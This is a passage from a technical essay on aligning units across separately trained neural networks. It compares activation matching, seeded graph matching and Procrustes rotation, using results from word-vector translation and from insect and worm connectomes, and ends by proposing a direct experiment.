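This is the same formula as for matching a typical unit by its weights to anchors, with inputs in place of anchors. A shared input can serve as an anchor because it is known to correspond in both networks and each unit has a number that relates to it. For 3,072 units and a correlation of 0.3, about 180 inputs are enough, though text needs more tokens than this because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Running 180 inputs takes seconds and is much less work than verifying 180 anchors.

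Researchers who merge networks use activation matching as an alternative to weight matching. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes weight matching as more efficient, because it doesn't require running the networks, but less accurate, because it ignores the data. Sharma and colleagues found that activation matching usually did better, but that the two did equally well on wide networks at the end of training.

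A recent version by Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, records only whether each neuron is on for each input. It compares two neurons by their Jaccard similarity, the number of inputs that activate both divided by the number that activate at least one. If one neuron is on for inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5 and the other for 2, 3, 5 and 8, the similarity is 3/5.

With many inputs, these on-off lists get long, so Kutomanov shortens them with MinHash, which puts the inputs in a random order and records the first one that activates each neuron. The chance that two neurons have the same first input equals their Jaccard similarity, so a few hundred random orders give a good estimate. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the best pairing. Kutomanov treats neurons that are always off, always on or identical on the sample as special cases, because their lists can't identify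 them.

### When a graph might still help

Activation matching seems to be impossible or unreliable in five situations. Some of these cause less trouble than expected, and in others anchors are also hard to get.

**No shared inputs.** Suppose two hospitals have each trained a model on their own patients' scans and aren't allowed to share the scans. They can still run both models on public scans, because the inputs don't have to come from the training data. Kutomanov also lists randomly generated inputs as an option, although units may not respond to these as they do to real ones. Activation matching is impossible only if the hospitals can exchange only statistics and can't run each other's models. Each could then build a correlation graph from its own data. They could propose anchors by describing what activates each unit, but the anchors would be weak because the hospitals couldn't test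 whether two units respond to the same scan.

**Different kinds of input.** An image model and a language model can't process the same file, but a researcher can approximate shared input by giving one a photograph and the other its caption. Without such pairs, a researcher could still propose an anchor, for example between a unit that responds to pictures of dogs and one that responds to the word "dog". Checking that anchor properly would require collecting pictures and texts about the same things, which could then serve as inputs for activation matching. For two language models with different vocabularies, one can run both on the same text and compare activations at the ends of words.

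Having to align networks from their weights alone is rarer than it sounds, because anyone who has a network's weights and knows its architecture can usually run it. It can happen if nobody knows how to prepare the inputs, or if there are too many networks to run. *Latent States in Neural Networks* uses only weights and aligns many training runs at once. It averages the labelled weights of corresponding units over all the runs, matches each run to this average, recalculates the average, and repeats. But one can't verify hidden anchors without running the networks, because the tests that work between models compare activations or effects.

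**Units that rarely fire.** If a feature is active on one token in a million, the 10,000 to 30,000 tokens that Lan and colleagues used would most likely not activate it. The 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used would activate it about 100 times. Running the second model only on texts that activate the feature in the first saves computation, but someone still has to find those texts. For a behaviour that a model shows only in unusual circumstances, they may not exist in any available dataset. A graph made from weights can be built without such texts, and activation matching can easily supply anchors from the units that fire often. The rare unit may still have no counterpart, since features that fail to recur between SAEs tend to fire less often.

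Near-duplicate units respond to almost the same inputs but may pass their signals to different parts of the network. Their activations hardly distinguish them, but their outgoing weights do if we know which units in the next layer correspond across the two networks. Activation matching can often find those correspondences too. If the near-duplicates also have the same outgoing connections, mixing them up hardly matters.

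In the last two situations, the two approaches work best together. Activation matching provides many reliable pairs with little compute, and graph matching then uses these pairs as anchors for the units that activations can't match reliably. *Covariate-assisted graph matching* (2025) similarly adds other information about nodes and edges to seeded graph matching, and reports a significant improvement over methods that use the structure alone. In a neural network, the extra information could be the correlations between activations.

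### Fitting a rotation to the anchors

Procrustes alignment uses the same anchors but no graph. It applies when each unit has a vector, such as the direction of an SAE feature, and the vectors in the two models differ mainly by a rotation. The method finds the rotation that brings the anchors as close together as possible, applies it to all the other units, and pairs each with its nearest neighbour.

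Suppose one anchor has the vector $(1, 0)$ in the first model and $(0, 1)$ in the second, and another has $(0, 1)$ in the first and $(-1, 0)$ in the second. A quarter turn anticlockwise fits both exactly. The same turn moves a third unit from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(-0.6, 0.8)$. If the second model has a unit at $(-0.58, 0.81)$, that unit is probably the third unit's counterpart.

Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the anchors' vectors in the two models. Procrustes alignment finds the matrix $W$ that minimises $\lVert XW - Y\rVert^2$ while preserving all lengths and angles, so $W$ can include reflections as well as rotations. The exact solution is $W = UV^{\top}$, where $USV^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^{\top}Y$.

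There is a close connection to the weighted anchor score. Suppose one builds a graph in each model with the dot products between vectors as edge weights. For two units with vectors $x$ and $y$, written as columns, the anchor score and the similarity after Procrustes alignment are then

$$x^{\top}USV^{\top}y \qquad\text{and}\qquad x^{\top}UV^{\top}y.$$

The only difference between the anchor score and Procrustes alignment is $S$, which measures how much evidence the anchors give about each direction. With 100 anchors in a 300-dimensional space, at least 200 of the 300 values in $S$ are zero, so those directions don't affect the anchor score. Procrustes alignment has to rotate them arbitrarily, and it gives them as much weight as the directions the anchors determine. It is therefore likely to do badly until there are more anchors than dimensions, which means more than 768 anchors for SAE features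 in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small.

If both models can run on the same inputs, one can fit the map to their activations instead, without anchors. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) did this in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* with image classifiers from separate training runs. They passed the first network's activations at one layer through the fitted map and into the rest of the second network. A general linear map fitted to the activations worked fairly well in many layers but failed badly in others. In later layers, a rotation did as well as the general map. When they trained the map to preserve the second network's outputs, even the worst layer kept 80% of its accuracy. They also cite earlier work showing that reordering units can't fully match two such networks, so a good fit doesn't mean each unit has a single counterpart.

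### A comparison on word vectors

The best direct comparison of graph matching and rotation comes from translation. In *An Analysis of Euclidean vs. Graph-Based Framing for Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, Marchisio, Park and colleagues (2021) tried to recover a dictionary from two languages' word vectors. The program fastText had learned these 300-dimensional vectors separately from each language's Wikipedia. The anchors were known translations, starting with the most frequent words.

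For the graph side, they used Fishkind and colleagues' algorithm for seeded graph matching (SGM). Every word was a node, and every two words in a language had an edge weighted by the cosine between their vectors. SGM works on all the words at once:

1. Start with a table that gives every possible pair some weight, for example by dividing each word's weight equally among all its candidates.
2. Score each pair by how much the two graphs' agreement would rise if it had more weight. Part of the score comes from the anchors and the rest from the current table.
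3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and move the table towards it by whatever distance increases the agreement most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the table settles, then round it to a one-to-one pairing.

Besides distinguishing correct pairings from equally good wrong ones, anchors help this search find the best pairing. Fishkind and colleagues tested this effect on 50 pairs of random graphs with 30 nodes each, small enough to calculate the best possible pairing exactly. SGM found that pairing in all 50 cases with two anchors, but in only 23 without anchors.

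Unlike percolation, SGM doesn't spread outward from the anchors, and it doesn't finalise any pair until the end. Counting marks, as percolation does, would be useless in the word graphs because every node neighbours every other. SGM also takes much longer on large graphs, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of unmatched nodes. Matching two SAEs with 16,384 features would take about 40 times as long as matching 4,800 words, while percolation can handle sparse graphs with a million nodes.

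The table gives the percentage of the remaining English words that each method translated correctly into German. In the repeated versions, Marchisio and colleagues ran each method in both directions for ten rounds, using the pairs on which the two directions agreed as anchors for the next round.

| Anchors | Words left to match | Procrustes, once | SGM, once | Procrustes, repeated | SGM, repeated |
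|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,803 | 3.6 | 45.8 | 61.3 | 47.2 |
| 200 | 4,703 | 16.1 | 47.3 | 61.5 | 48.2 |
| 500 | 4,403 | 44.9 | 51.9 | 62.6 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 | 3,903 | 57.2 | 54.9 | 63.0 | 54.7 |
| 2,000 | 2,903 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 65.2 | 61.4 |
| 4,000 | 903 | 70.8 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 74.2 |

With 100 anchors and a single round, SGM did far better than Procrustes. The results from Russian to English were similar, at 50.1% for SGM and 4.1% for Procrustes. Procrustes improved most between 200 and 500 anchors, which fits the argument about dimensions, since the vectors have 300 dimensions.

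Repeating the two methods reversed their order. From 100 anchors, repeated Procrustes reached 61.3% for German, and 62.4% from Russian to English against 51.6% for SGM. This is probably because the methods treat wrong anchors differently. Procrustes fits one rotation to all the anchors, so the correct ones can outweigh the wrong ones, and a wrong anchor doesn't have to appear in the result. SGM always keeps its anchors, so mistakes from one round persist in the next. When Marchisio and colleagues passed on random subsets of the new pairs, so that some mistakes could be dropped, SGM's scores with 100 anchors rose a little more, to 50.2% for German and 56.3% for Russian.

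Basic percolation also keeps every pair it accepts, so this result is a warning for it too.

Marchisio and colleagues also simulated a person who checks the proposed pairs after each round and passes on only the correct ones. With 100 starting anchors, this raised SGM from 47.2 to 56.6% for German and from 51.6 to 62.5% for Russian. Procrustes rose to 66.1 and 71.0%. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to verify anchors by hand, but it required a lot of checking, because the simulated person judged every proposal in both directions, which means thousands of pairs in the first round alone.

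Combining the methods also helped. Marchisio and colleagues alternated SGM with several rounds of Procrustes, each using the other's output as anchors. With 100 anchors, the gain over the best single method was small, from 62.1 to 62.2% for German and from 62.7 to 64.0% for Russian. With 2,000 anchors, the gain was larger, from 65.2 to 69.7% for German and from 68.2 to 73.1% for Russian. The final answers were better when taken from Procrustes if there were few anchors and from SGM if there were many.

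The test set shrinks as the number of anchors grows, so the rows of the table don't form a simple learning curve. In the Russian test, 4,000 anchors left only 84 words. SGM scored 89.3% on them, but it had only 84 English words to choose from. Procrustes can pick a word that already belongs to an anchor, so it doesn't get this advantage. The remaining words are also rarer, which may make them harder to match. The rows with few anchors are the most informative for aligning neural networks.

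Marchisio, Saad-Eldin and colleagues (2022) repeated the single-round comparison for 40 language pairs in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low-Resource Languages using Graph Matching via Optimal Transport*. With 25 anchors, SGM got more than 10% of the words right for 33 of the pairs. Procrustes didn't get above about 10% even with 100 anchors, except between closely related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese.

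They also tried a variant called GOAT. When several pairings are equally good in step 3, SGM picks one arbitrarily, while GOAT moves towards an average of them. With 25 anchors, this raised English-to-Bengali accuracy from 12.9% to 31.9%. In general, SGM needed at least 200 anchors to match GOAT's results with 25. Horioka and colleagues' method for neural networks benefits from a similar delay in choosing a single partner.

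These results may not carry over fully to neural networks. The same kind of graph is easy to build from the directions of SAE features, but many features have no counterpart in the other model, whereas each word in the dictionary had a translation. Given the weak agreement that Lan and colleagues found, the angles between features may also agree less well between models than the angles between words do between languages. Both differences would hurt the graph method, and the second would hurt Procrustes too.

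### Tests on nerve cells

Tests on real nervous systems are closer to the problem in another way, since the nodes are neurons and the edges are their connections. Fishkind and colleagues tried to match the 279 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* across two graphs, one of its chemical synapses, which send signals by releasing substances, and one of its electrical synapses, which pass current directly.

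Even with 200 randomly chosen anchors, SGM correctly matched only about 13 of the other 79 neurons. That is about 16%, far above the 1.3% expected by chance. Running the algorithm 50 times from different starting points and ranking each neuron's candidates by how often they came up helped a little. With 20 anchors, the right neuron was among the top 20 candidates nearly 20% of the time, against about 8% by chance.

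Figures in *A Joint Graph Inference Case Study* (Chen, Vogelstein and colleagues, 2018) help explain the poor result. The electrical graph has only 514 edges. A neuron has fewer than four electrical neighbours on average, and 26 neurons have none. Even if every electrical connection had a chemical one beside it, there would be little evidence for each pair. The 26 isolated neurons also make it hard to explain the perfect score that Fraiman and Nisenzon report for the same worm with 90% of the neurons as anchors. If the anchors were chosen at random, the remaining tenth would usually include two or more isolated neurons, which the electrical graph can't tell apart. Fraiman and Nisenzon may have prepared the data differently.

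SGM was significantly better at matching neurons to others of the same class, meaning sensory neurons, motor neurons, or the interneurons between them. This is an easier test, since a random pairing would get the class right about 35% of the time, based on the class sizes that Chen and colleagues give. Still, Fishkind and colleagues conclude that the two graphs agree at the level of classes rather than individual neurons. Matching two trained networks might likewise find the right group of features but not the right feature.

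In another test, Fishkind and colleagues used SGM to match 1,382 English Wikipedia articles to their French versions by the links between articles. With 50 anchors, they matched more than half correctly. When they left out the 59 French articles with no path of links to the main part of the graph, accuracy fell to about 20%, even though they used a version of SGM designed for graphs of different sizes. Such a large drop from removing 4% of the nodes suggests that SGM may perform poorly when some units have no counterpart.

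The left and right halves of an animal's brain offer a more hopeful comparison. In worms and insects, most neurons on one side have a partner on the other. In *Bisected graph matching improves automated pairing of bilaterally homologous neurons from connectomes*, Pedigo, Winding and colleagues (2023) matched the two sides of five nervous systems for which biologists already knew the pairs. The largest, part of the brain of a fruit fly larva, had 620 known pairs. Each edge weight was the number of synapses between two neurons.

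An ordinary matching algorithm compares only the connections within each side. Pedigo and colleagues added the connections between the two sides, which improved accuracy in all five nervous systems. They also combined chemical and electrical connections in *C. elegans*. In the preprint's figures, accuracy without any anchors ranged from 5 to 82% in the hermaphrodite worm and from 3 to 62% in the male, depending on which connections they used. Using all the connections gave the best result in both.

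But more edges don't always help. In simulations with ten nodes on each side, adding uncorrelated crossing connections lowered accuracy by about 29%, and crossing connections began to help only when their correlation was above about 0.4. In the real nervous systems, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.88 for crossing connections and between 0.79 and 0.88 for connections within the two sides. The rough estimates for separately trained networks were only 0.13 to 0.36. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because most pairs of nerve cells have no connection, but the gap is large enough to make the 82% a poor forecast for trained networks.

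Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) came closest to growing a matching from verified anchors in *The connectome of an insect brain*, which maps the whole brain of a fruit fly larva, with 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. They started from 406 neuron pairs known from earlier publications and ran seeded graph matching 50 times from different starting points. They ranked the proposed pairs by how often they came up, reviewed each one by hand, and added the confirmed pairs to the anchors. They repeated the process until they could find no more reasonable pairs, by which point 93% of the brain's neurons had a partner.

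This shows that the procedure can work on a network of several thousand neurons, but the conditions were good. The 406 starting pairs were roughly a third of the final number. The reviewers also had independent evidence, because they could look at each neuron's shape, which the matching algorithm hadn't used. For artificial units, that evidence would have to come from activations and effects.

Winding and colleagues also found that connections of one or two synapses mostly appeared on only one side of the brain, while more than 80% of those with at least five synapses appeared on both, as did more than 95% of those with at least ten. If the strongest weights of trained networks agreed this well, keeping only those weights would produce a very good graph for percolation. In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.5, only 13% of the strongest weights agreed. The fly's two sides follow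 the same developmental plan, but two training runs start from unrelated random weights, so there is no reason to expect the fly's level of agreement without measuring it.

### No direct test yet

No one seems to have published an experiment that starts with a few verified anchors and grows a matching between the hidden units of two separately trained artificial networks, either by percolation or by seeded graph matching.

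When Horioka and colleagues match shuffled copies of a single network, as they also did with the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18, they know the correct match for every unit. But recovering those matches mainly checks that the algorithm works. The word vectors were trained separately, and fastText is a small neural network, but its words are labelled inputs rather than hidden units. The fly study used verified anchors and separate halves of a brain, but not artificial networks.

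A small network would be enough for a direct test. One could train it twice, use activation matching on many inputs to find the pairs of units that clearly correspond, and reveal 20 or 50 of those pairs as anchors. One would then count how many of the remaining pairs each method recovers from the weights. Weight matching with only the labelled inputs and outputs would be the natural baseline, because it would show whether the anchors help. Since all of these pairs would be ones that activation matching can find, the test would also need a separate set of rarely active units, with inputs chosen to activate them.
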